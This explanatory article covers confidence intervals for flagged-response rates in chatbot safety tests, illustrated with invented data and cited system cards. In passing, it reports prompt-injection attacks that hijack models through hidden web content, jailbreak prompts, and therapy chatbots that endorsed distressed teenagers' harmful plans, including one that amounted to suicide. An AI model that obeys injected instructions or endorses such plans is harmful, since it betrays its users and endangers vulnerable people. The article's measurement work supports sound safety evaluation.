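# Confidence intervals for flagged chatbot response rates measured on few scenarios

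## What does a flagged-response rate count, and what does its interval claim?

A flagged-response rate is the percentage of a chatbot's responses, or of its conversations, that show a defined bad behaviour in a safety test. AI developers publish these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. The test includes a limited number of conversations, so running it again would give a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. Determining how wide the range should be is harder than it seems, because a test with hundreds of conversations often takes them all from ten or twenty situations.

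### From scenario to percentage

The test begins with a scenario, a situation such as a user wanting help to stop taking a prescribed medication. Researchers pair it with a persona for the user, such as an anxious teenager. A language model called the simulated user receives both descriptions and writes the user's messages, responding to the tested chatbot's answers for some number of turns. Then a judge, usually another language model, uses written criteria to decide whether to flag the transcript.

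Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a procedure of this kind. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests.) Policy experts specify the user's persona, objectives and tactics, an older model writes the user's turns, and each conversation is graded with a rubric for its risk area. A suite on political influence operations has 160 conversations, 10 for each of 16 scenarios. Because each risk area has its own rubric, Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas.

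The same scenario and persona can produce a flag in one run and none in the next. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, names hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as further sources of variation. Small differences grow during a conversation because a different first answer draws a different reply from the simulated user. Testers therefore run repeats, which are fresh conversations with the same scenario, persona and models.

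### Responses, conversations, attempts

Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single bad response spoils a conversation of any length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers similar ground, with simulated users who press the model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but the unit there is the message: the published figure is the share of assistant messages that do not violate policy. (Both companies print the good share; the flagged rate is what remains up to 100%.)

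The same behaviour can produce very different rates under the two counts. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the 2,000 responses in 200 conversations of ten responses each. The rate per response is 1.5%. The share of conversations with at least one flag is 15% if each flag falls in a different conversation, but only 1.5% if the flags cover every response in three conversations.

The share of conversations with at least one flag also depends on how long the conversations are. If each response had an independent 1.5% chance of being flagged, a conversation of ten responses would contain at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. With thirty responses, the probability would rise to about 36%, even though the chance per response is the same.

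A rate measured over repeated attempts can also result from very different success rates per attempt. OpenAI cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which web pages and other outside content carry hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only 0.6% per attempt would produce the 8.5% figure. The average success rate per attempt would instead be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others.

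The better unit depends on the harm. If a single answer can do the damage, such as one that gives a lethal dose, the any-flag rate is closer to what matters. Flattery does its harm gradually, over many responses, so the share of responses flagged is probably more informative.

### An invented test

A small invented data set makes the statistics easier to follow. Two chatbots, model A and model B, face the same 10 scenarios. Each scenario runs with 4 personas and 5 repeats per persona, which makes 20 conversations per scenario and 200 per model. The judge makes one decision per conversation, flag or no flag.

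| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, flags out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Model B, flags out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 48 of 200 | 24% |

These results leave open how precise the 15% estimate is, and whether model B is worse than model A or only appears so by chance. The row for model A gives some reason for caution, since three of the ten scenarios supply 23 of its 30 flags.

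### What an interval is an interval for

To say how uncertain the 15% is, we need a true value to compare it with. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines that value in the standard way, by treating the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. The true value is the average score over that whole population, which nobody ever observes, and the estimate is the average over the questions actually asked. For model A, the true rate is the share of conversations that the judge would flag if the test went on forever, and 15% is the estimate. Going on forever could mean endless new conversations on the same ten scenarios or an endless supply of new scenarios, and the true rate may differ between the two.

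If the testers repeated the whole test many times, with 200 new conversations each time, the rate might be 13% in one repetition and 16.5% in another. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of these rates, or their typical distance from their average. In practice, the testers run the test once and use a formula to estimate the spread from that data set. The simplest formula, which treats all 200 conversations as independent, gives model A a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

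A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Miller calculates it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for model A gives 15% ± 4.9 points, or 10.1% to 19.9%. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a method's intervals actually contain the true value. The coverage of a 95% interval can be much lower than 95% if the formula's assumptions fail, and the assumption of independence is doubtful for conversations that share a scenario.

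### Where the 95% belongs

The 95% describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions, each with different endpoints. It is not the probability that model A's true rate lies between 10.1% and 19.9%. The true rate is fixed, and so are the endpoints once computed, so this particular interval either contains the true rate or does not.

This distinction matters when there is other evidence. Suppose testers had already run 1,000 conversations with model A under the same conditions and the judge had flagged 100 of them (10%). The interval from the new 200 conversations is still 10.1% to 19.9%, and the procedure that produced it is as good as before. But someone who knew the earlier result would not give this interval a 95% chance of containing the true rate, because most of the evidence now points to a rate near or just below its lower end.

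A Bayesian credible interval does give the probability that the true rate lies in a given range, which is what people want to know. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible true rates before the test, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and with the conversations again treated as independent, model A's 30 flags in 200 give an interval from 10.7% to 20.6%. Adding the 1,000 earlier conversations changes the interval to 9.2% to 12.7%. With those conversations included, the probability that the true rate lies between 10.1% and 19.9% is a little over 80%. These results depend on the prior, so two analysts who start from different priors will get different intervals from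 the same flags.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo calls the distinction between the two kinds of interval pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and notes that they usually converge on large data sets. This view is reasonable for model A with a flat prior, where the endpoints of the two intervals differ by less than a point. It is less reasonable when there is little data or solid earlier evidence, and a small test on a new version of a familiar model may well have both.

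### Random error and bias

The standard error and the interval describe random error, the variation in the rate that comes from which conversations happened to occur. Collecting four times as many independent conversations halves the standard error. Bias shifts the rate in the same direction every time the measurement is repeated, and more data does not reduce it.

Suppose careful human raters would find the bad behaviour in 12% of model A's conversations, but an over-strict judge adds three points, giving a measured rate of 15%. With 200 conversations, the interval runs from 10.1% to 19.9%, which includes 12%. With 20,000 independent conversations and the same measured rate, it runs from about 14.5% to 15.5%. The larger test is more precise, but its interval will almost certainly exclude the correct rate of 12%.

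Developers describe biases of this sort in their own tests. Anthropic deliberately grades single harmful requests conservatively. As a result, many responses about illegal drugs counted as failures because of their procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged use. OpenAI built its mental-health conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit uses one model to probe another across about 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic notes that, among other blind spots, simulated situations may not unfold as real ones would and most of the sessions are in English. The confidence interval does not account for any of these biases. An interval around model A's 15% applies only to the rate on this test, with this judge and these simulated users. Running more repeats would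 not show how often real users would meet the behaviour.

### Three meanings of "±"

Even the random error can be unclear in a report, because the number after the ± sign can be any of several quantities. For model A, "15% ± 2.5" would give the standard error and "15% ± 4.9" the 95% interval, and both would be correct. Some reports give the standard deviation over runs instead. If model A's five passes through its 40 pairs of scenario and persona had produced 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 flags, the rates would range from 10% to 20%, and a report might print "15% ± 4.0". The 4.0 measures how much the rate varies between passes of 40 conversations. It would stay near 4 after fifty passes, while the standard error of the average would keep falling as passes were added.

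Mistaking a standard error for a 95% interval makes a result look about twice as precise as it is. A range of one standard error on either side has only about 68% coverage, but according to Arawjo, readers treat it as close to certain. Arawjo informally surveyed charts from AI developers and evaluators and found mostly standard errors or error bars without a clear label. The only report with 95% intervals came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. This works as long as the figure is always labelled as a standard error, because readers can then calculate from "65.5% (0.7%)" that the 95% interval is roughly 64.1% to 66.9%.

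The system cards of September 2026 are inconsistent in how they report and define intervals. OpenAI says that the brackets in its table of fixed jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its refusals, show 95% confidence intervals. In the same card's table of health scores, the brackets hold an unadjusted score and the average answer length, and the rates of misaligned actions in simulated workplaces have no intervals. Anthropic labels the error bars on its behavioural-audit charts as 95% intervals, but uses "±" in its tables of safety rates without defining it in the captions.

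In one of those tables, the new model's harmless rate on 300 harmful prompts about elections was 99.67% (± 0.66%), or one failure in 300. The standard error of that rate is 0.33 points, so the ± figure must be the half-width of a 95% interval. Another entry, 0.67% (± 0.93%), corresponds to two refusals in 300 harmless prompts. Its standard error is 0.47 points, which fits the same reading.

Whether "±" marks a 95% interval or a standard error matters more in the card's results on suicide and self-harm. In multi-turn conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Anthropic reports appropriate behaviour in 60% (± 14%) of conversations for the new model and 54% (± 14%) for Claude Mythos 5. If "±" again marks a 95% interval, the new model's interval runs from 46% to 74%, about as wide as 47 independent conversations would give. If it marks a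 standard error, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 87%, about as wide as 12 would give. The election figures make the first reading much more likely, but even then the new model's interval includes the older model's 54%. Anthropic calls the two models' overall performance in this area comparable.

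## Which interval suits a proportion from few responses?

Several formulas convert a count of flags into a 95% confidence interval. They give nearly the same interval for thousands of conversations but different intervals for twenty, where the most familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is the least reliable. All of them assume that the conversations are independent and equally likely to produce a flag. Conversations that share a scenario usually violate this assumption, but the choice of formula matters even when the assumption holds.

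### The Wald interval

Statisticians call the familiar formula the Wald interval. If the judge flags x of n conversations, the observed rate is p̂ = x/n, and the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error of a proportion. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, if we repeated a measurement many times, and each time averaged many independent results, the averages would approximately follow this curve. This formula gave Model A's interval of 10.1% to 19.9%.

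The weakness of the Wald interval is that its standard error depends on the observed rate. If a test happens to produce too few flags, the rate is too low and the standard error too small, so the interval is short just when it needs to extend higher. With no flags, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Model A had no flags in 20 conversations on scenario 1, so the Wald interval would imply that the scenario never produces one.

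With one flag in 20 conversations, the Wald interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) state in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed rate is above zero but under 1/(1 + n/1.96²), which is 16.1% for 20 conversations. Seven of model A's ten scenarios would have a defective Wald interval. Three have no flags, so their intervals have zero width, and four have between one and three flags, so their lower limits are negative.

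### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, starts from the possible true rates. For each candidate rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it keeps p if so. The standard error uses the candidate rate instead of the observed one:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Take model A's observed 15% again. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 2.8 points and 15% would be 1.8 standard errors away, so 20% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 10%, the standard error would be only 2.1 points and 15% would be 2.4 standard errors away, so 10% drops out. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

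(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

For model A the interval is 10.7% to 20.6%. Its centre is 15.7%, the rate the test would have given with 3.84 extra conversations, half of them flagged. This pull towards 50% is considerable in a small test and becomes negligible as the test grows. It also keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each possible number of flags in n independent conversations. The lower limit is the true rate at which 30 or more flags would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which 30 or fewer would. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, writes these limits as percentiles of beta distributions, which are curves between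 0% and 100% whose shape depends on two numbers. If x is the number of flags, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For model A, the limits are 10.4% and 20.7%.

The Bayesian credible interval also uses a beta distribution. With a flat prior, x flags and n − x non-flags give the posterior Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this posterior are the limits of the 95% interval.

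| Flags | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 30 of 200 | 10.1% to 19.9% | 10.7% to 20.6% | 10.4% to 20.7% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

With 200 conversations, the choice of interval changes each limit by less than one percentage point. But with 20 conversations and one flag, the upper limit is about 15% for the Wald interval and about 24% for the others.

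Large tests have the same problem when flags are rare. Anthropic's election test had one failure in 300 harmful prompts, and the interval around its printed harmless rate, 99.67% (± 0.66%), extends past 100%. Capping it at 100% would not fix the other end, because the Wald interval's upper limit for the failure rate would still be 1.0%, compared with 1.9% for the Wilson interval.

### When the judge flags nothing

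Safety tests often find no flagged responses, and it is easy to read too much into that result. If model A's true rate on scenario 1 were 5%, 20 conversations would still contain no flags 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. At a true rate of 1%, they would contain none 82% of the time. Zero flags are therefore compatible with a true rate of zero and with many higher rates, so the useful figure is the highest rate that remains plausible.

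A short calculation gives that figure. If the true rate is p, the probability of no flags in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. We look for the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the true rate after n conversations without a flag, is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

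If none of 20 conversations is flagged, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15%. The exact limit is 13.9%, so the rule is slightly cautious, but the difference almost disappears by 200 conversations (1.50% against 1.49%). The Clopper-Pearson limit for 20 conversations is higher, at 16.8%, because it comes from a two-sided interval. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with a 5% chance of error that the limit falls below the true rate. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit for zero flags is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. Either convention is acceptable if the report states which one was used.

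Under the same rule, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Chatbots with millions of users can do frequent harm at rates well under 0.1%, which a test of 20 or even 200 conversations cannot distinguish from zero.

### How often each interval contains the true rate

In real tests nobody knows the true rate, so researchers check coverage by simulation. They choose a true rate, generate many data sets from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the chosen rate.

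Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each sample size (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent results). Wald intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every size. With 100 results, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even in the smallest samples.

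This set-up favours the Bayesian interval because the simulated rates come from the same flat prior that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with rates from other distributions, including one concentrated around 17%, not far from model A's rate. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the samples grew. Their coverage was generally no worse than that of the Wald intervals.

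An even spread of rates also makes the Wald interval look more accurate than it would be in safety testing, where most rates are low. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten percentage points of either end, and simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows average coverage by sample size and the lowest coverage for any single combination.

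| Interval | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

The bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method, draws new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the rates in those samples. If the judge flagged 0 of 20 conversations, every new sample also has 0 flags, so the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

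For a single yes-or-no rate measured on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and reports that it remained reasonable in larger samples. A close relative of the Beta interval, which starts from the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), scored marginally better on a measure that combines width and misses, but Arawjo preferred Wilson for consistency with the non-Bayesian methods in the accompanying software. That software reports no statistics below 15 items. Wilson also did well in samples from real benchmark results, where its average coverage was 95.8%, compared with 90.6% for Wald.

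A larger sample does not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage directly from the binomial distribution and found that it changes erratically with sample size. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because flags come in whole numbers. With 591 conversations, a single flag gives an upper limit just above 0.5%. With 592, the upper limit is just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate in the roughly 15% of tests that have exactly one flag.

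Textbooks often allow the Wald interval once the expected number of flags reaches 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that this condition does not guarantee good coverage, and a tester cannot check it without knowing the true rate. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) cites earlier work showing that, at a true rate of 10%, the Wald interval needs at least 286 observations to keep coverage at 93% or above, while the Jeffreys interval needs 47.

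### Guaranteed coverage and what it costs

The Wilson interval has 95% coverage on average, but it falls short at some true rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but it is wider. Many software packages call it the "exact" interval because it uses the exact binomial distribution, though its actual coverage is usually above 95%. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%, and it was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval.

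Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who insist on guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. Several statisticians who commented on their article disagreed. Corcoran and Mehta objected to treating coverage above 95% as equally bad as coverage below it, and Casella was uneasy about presenting any interval that fails to keep its stated level. These critics did not favour Clopper-Pearson in particular, because other methods guarantee the same coverage with shorter intervals. Thulin notes that those methods have odd properties, and that with some of them the 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval.

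Thulin also calculated how much width the guarantee adds. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals by about 1/n, almost regardless of the true rate. That is half a percentage point with 200 conversations and five points with 20. To get an interval five points wide at a true rate of 5%, a tester needs about 330 conversations with Clopper-Pearson and about 290 with Jeffreys.

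The Wilson interval's errors at low rates are also easier for a safety team to accept than the Wald interval's. The Wilson interval's coverage is worst at true rates very close to zero. With 200 conversations and a true rate just under 0.09%, it misses the true rate in about 16% of tests, because a single flag is enough to put its lower limit above that rate. Such a miss makes the chatbot look worse than it is. The Wald interval's misses at low rates mostly make the chatbot look better than it is, since they come from tests with few or no flags.

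Wilson is a sensible default for describing a rate. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval makes more sense when a rule depends on the limit, such as a developer's promise not to release a model unless the flagged rate is demonstrably below some threshold. Some regulators outside AI already require exact intervals, according to Thulin. However, the interval's coverage guarantee holds only if the count of flags follows a binomial distribution, which it doesn't when conversations are correlated.

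### How much the prior matters

The flat prior is an assumption, even though it looks neutral. The two parameters of a beta prior act like extra flagged and unflagged responses in the data. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), adds 1 of each, and the Jeffreys prior adds 0.5 of each. Switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior moves the limits by less than 0.2 percentage points for model A's 30 flags in 200 responses, but it lowers the upper limit from 16.1% to 11.7% for 0 flags in 20.

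A confident prior has a much larger effect. Suppose a developer believes that a new model behaves like its predecessor, and so adds 100 unflagged conversations to the flat prior. After 0 flags in 20 new conversations, the upper limit is 3.0%. The limit is this low almost entirely because of the prior, so it is only as reliable as the belief that the two models are alike. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the benchmark results determine the interval.

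The flat prior is odd in the opposite direction. Before any test, it gives a 90% probability to rates above 10%, which few people would believe of a rare failure in a well-tested product. Its interval also never includes zero, because the method always leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. After 0 flags in 20, for example, the lower limit is 0.1%.

Clopper-Pearson limits also have a Bayesian reading, in which each limit uses a different prior. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the lower limit corresponds to the prior Beta(0, 1), which leans heavily towards a rate of zero, and the upper limit to Beta(1, 0), which leans towards 100%. Each prior pushes its limit outward. The result is the same as calculating the flat-prior interval after removing one flag from the data for the lower limit and one non-flag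 for the upper. Removing one conversation makes a visible difference in a sample of 20 but hardly any in a sample of 200.

If a report gives the counts next to the interval, such as "0 of 20" or "30 of 200", readers can redo the calculation with a different method or prior, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

### Six answers from each chatbot

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) shows how little a handful of responses can establish about one chatbot. Clark tested ten publicly available therapy and companionship chatbots while posing as three fictional teenagers in distress. Each teenager asked the chatbot to endorse two harmful or ill-advised plans, such as dropping out of school to follow a divine command or going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. Clark pressed for a clear answer and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

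The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, though the study's tables by chatbot and by proposal each add up to 20. The Wilson interval is 21% to 44% for 19 of 60 and 23% to 46% for 20 of 60, so the discrepancy is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

The figures for single chatbots are much less certain. Three chatbots, including the companion app Replika, endorsed three of the six proposals. The Wilson interval for 3 of 6 is 19% to 81%, so six answers are too few to tell whether such a chatbot would endorse one harmful plan in five or four in five. Six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, endorsed one proposal each, which gives an interval of 3% to 56%.

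Clark singles out four chatbots as especially ineffective because they endorsed half or more of the proposals. Chance could produce much of that pattern. If all ten chatbots had the same one-in-three probability of endorsing any proposal, about three of them would endorse three or more out of six. The companion app Nomi AI endorsed five of six, which is harder to attribute to chance because at least one of ten such chatbots would endorse five or more only about one time in six. Its Wilson interval is wide, 44% to 97%, but excludes a low rate.

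Some of the study's findings need no interval. Three chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark meant as a euphemism for suicide, and one such answer is enough to show that a chatbot can give it. But the overall rate of 32% depends heavily on the choice of proposals. Nine of the ten chatbots endorsed the girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact, and none endorsed a manic boy's plan to try cocaine. Two more proposals like the month of isolation would have raised the overall rate considerably, and the Wilson interval does not account for this because it treats the 60 answers as independent.

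## Why do many conversations from a few scenarios carry little information?

Model A's 200 conversations came from only ten scenarios, so they are not independent. Anyone who has seen the first few conversations from a scenario can predict the rest better than chance, so each further one adds less information than a conversation from a new scenario would. Pollsters who interview many people in a few towns have the same problem, and the standard correction comes from survey statistics.

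### What conversations from one scenario share

All 20 conversations from a scenario contain the same situation, the same request and the same temptation to answer badly. If a chatbot tends to go along with a user who wants to stop a medication, it will probably do so in many of the repeats, whatever the exact wording. In effect, each scenario has a true rate of its own. Its 20 conversations measure that rate and reveal little about the other scenarios. (Shared personas create a second grouping, which we ignore for now.)

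Model A's true flag rate clearly differs between scenarios. If all ten scenarios had a true rate of 15%, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation is 17.8 points. At that true rate, about one scenario in 4,000 would have at least 10 flags in 20 conversations, as scenario 10 did.

The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are scenarios. The variance of the ten observed rates is 0.0317, but part of that is chance. Within a scenario, single conversations (scored 1 for a flag and 0 for none) have an average variance of 0.104, so the average of 20 of them still has a variance of 0.104/20, or 0.0052. Subtracting this leaves 0.0265 for real differences between scenarios:

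intraclass correlation = 0.0265 / (0.0265 + 0.104) ≈ 0.20

This number is also the correlation between two conversations from the same scenario. If the judge flags one of model A's conversations, the chance that it flags another from the same scenario is about 32%, compared with 15% for a conversation chosen at random.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has k scenarios with m conversations each, so n = km conversations in total. Each result has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for a true rate p. If the intraclass correlation is ρ, two results from the same scenario have covariance ρσ², and results from different scenarios have covariance zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so the number of flags in one scenario has variance

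mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the k scenarios multiplies this by k. Turning the count into a rate divides it by n², which gives

variance of the rate = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for n independent conversations. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision. The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so clustering doesn't reduce precision, but it equals m when ρ = 1, so 20 conversations from one scenario give no more information than a single conversation.

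For model A, the formula gives 1 + 19 × 0.20, or 4.8. We can also estimate this ratio directly from the ten scenario rates, without using the correlation. Their standard deviation of 17.8 points, divided by √10, gives a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 2.5 points if we treat all 200 conversations as independent. The ratio of the two variances is 5.0, which differs slightly from 4.8 because of small-sample corrections. The 200 conversations therefore carry about as much information as 40 independent ones.

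More repeats of each scenario would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 50 here. Even 1,000 conversations from the same ten scenarios would carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

We also need a larger multiplier than 1.96, because we estimated the standard error from only ten numbers. We take the multiplier from the t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. For ten scenarios, it has 9 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.262, so the interval is 15% ± 12.7 points, or 2% to 28%. Alternatively, we can use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula, as if the judge had flagged 6 of 40 conversations, which gives 7% to 29%. Both intervals are wider than the Wilson interval for 200 independent conversations, which was 10.7% to 20.6%.

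These wider intervals apply to the rate across further scenarios of the same kind. If testers care only about these ten, differences between scenarios add no error, and the standard error is 2.3 points, slightly below the naive figure.

### No flags in 200 conversations

Clustering matters most when the judge flags nothing. If it flags none of 200 independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1.5%. But if the 200 conversations come from ten scenarios, and each scenario produces the behaviour always or never, there are only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

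The true correlation probably lies between these extremes, but testers cannot estimate it from data with no flags. All ten scenario rates are zero, so their spread is zero and the intraclass correlation is undefined. Testers have to borrow a value, such as one from an earlier model's results on the same scenarios.

| Assumed intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit after 0 flags in 200 |
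|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 42 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If a report gives only "0 of 200", readers will assume the first row of the table applies. If it also gives the number of scenarios, they can at least work out the last row.

### Clustered standard errors

The design-effect formula needs equal numbers of conversations per scenario. Miller recommends a more general method from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. Subtract the overall rate from each result, add up these deviations within each cluster, square the sums, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n:

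SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)² )

Deviations within a cluster are summed before squaring, so they mostly cancel if the results are independent but add up if the results resemble one another, which increases the standard error. There is no need to estimate the correlation separately.

Model A averages 3 flags per scenario, so the ten sums are −3, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 2, 5 and 7. Their squares add up to 114, and √114/200 gives 5.3 points, slightly less than the 5.6 points above because the formula doesn't correct for the small number of clusters.

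Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same school math problems in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one, and the last column is calculated from it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Effective sample size |
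|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score because it has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H. Model A's ratio of 2.2 lies between those of MGSM and DROP. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. Repeated answers to one question create the same problem, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were separate questions.

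### Why ten clusters are too few for the formula

The theory behind clustered standard errors assumes a large number of clusters, and adding conversations to each cluster doesn't make up for having few. Miller's benchmarks have at least 250 clusters. With only ten, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. If model A's testers had happened not to write scenario 10, the rate would have been 11% instead of 15%, and the standard error would have been 4.5 points instead of 5.6.

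That example also shows the more serious problem, because both numbers fell together. Most scenarios produce few flags and a handful produce many, so a small set can easily miss that handful. When it does, the clustered interval fails in the same way as the Wald interval does when a test happens to produce few flags.

When there are few clusters, the t multiplier widens the interval to allow for a noisy standard error. Bias-reduced standard errors correct for deviations that are slightly too small because they are measured from an average of the same clusters. For a plain average over k clusters of equal size, the correction multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1), which raises model A's standard error from 5.3 points to 5.6. The correction matters more when a few large scenarios dominate the data.

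The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with a reference distribution built from the data. To test whether the true rate could be 25%, for example, we take each scenario's deviation from 25% and toss a coin to decide whether to reverse its sign. Repeating this for all scenarios many times shows how far the average deviation would be from zero by chance. If the actual average is farther from zero than about 95% of these simulated averages, we exclude 25% from the interval. Ten scenarios allow only 1,024 patterns of signs, so a computer can try them all. For model A, the interval runs from 2.5% to 28%, almost the same as the t interval.

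With five scenarios, there are only 32 patterns. The actual pattern and its mirror image always tie for the most extreme result, and together they make up 6.25% of the total. The method therefore cannot reject any candidate rate at the 5% level, so it gives no usable interval.

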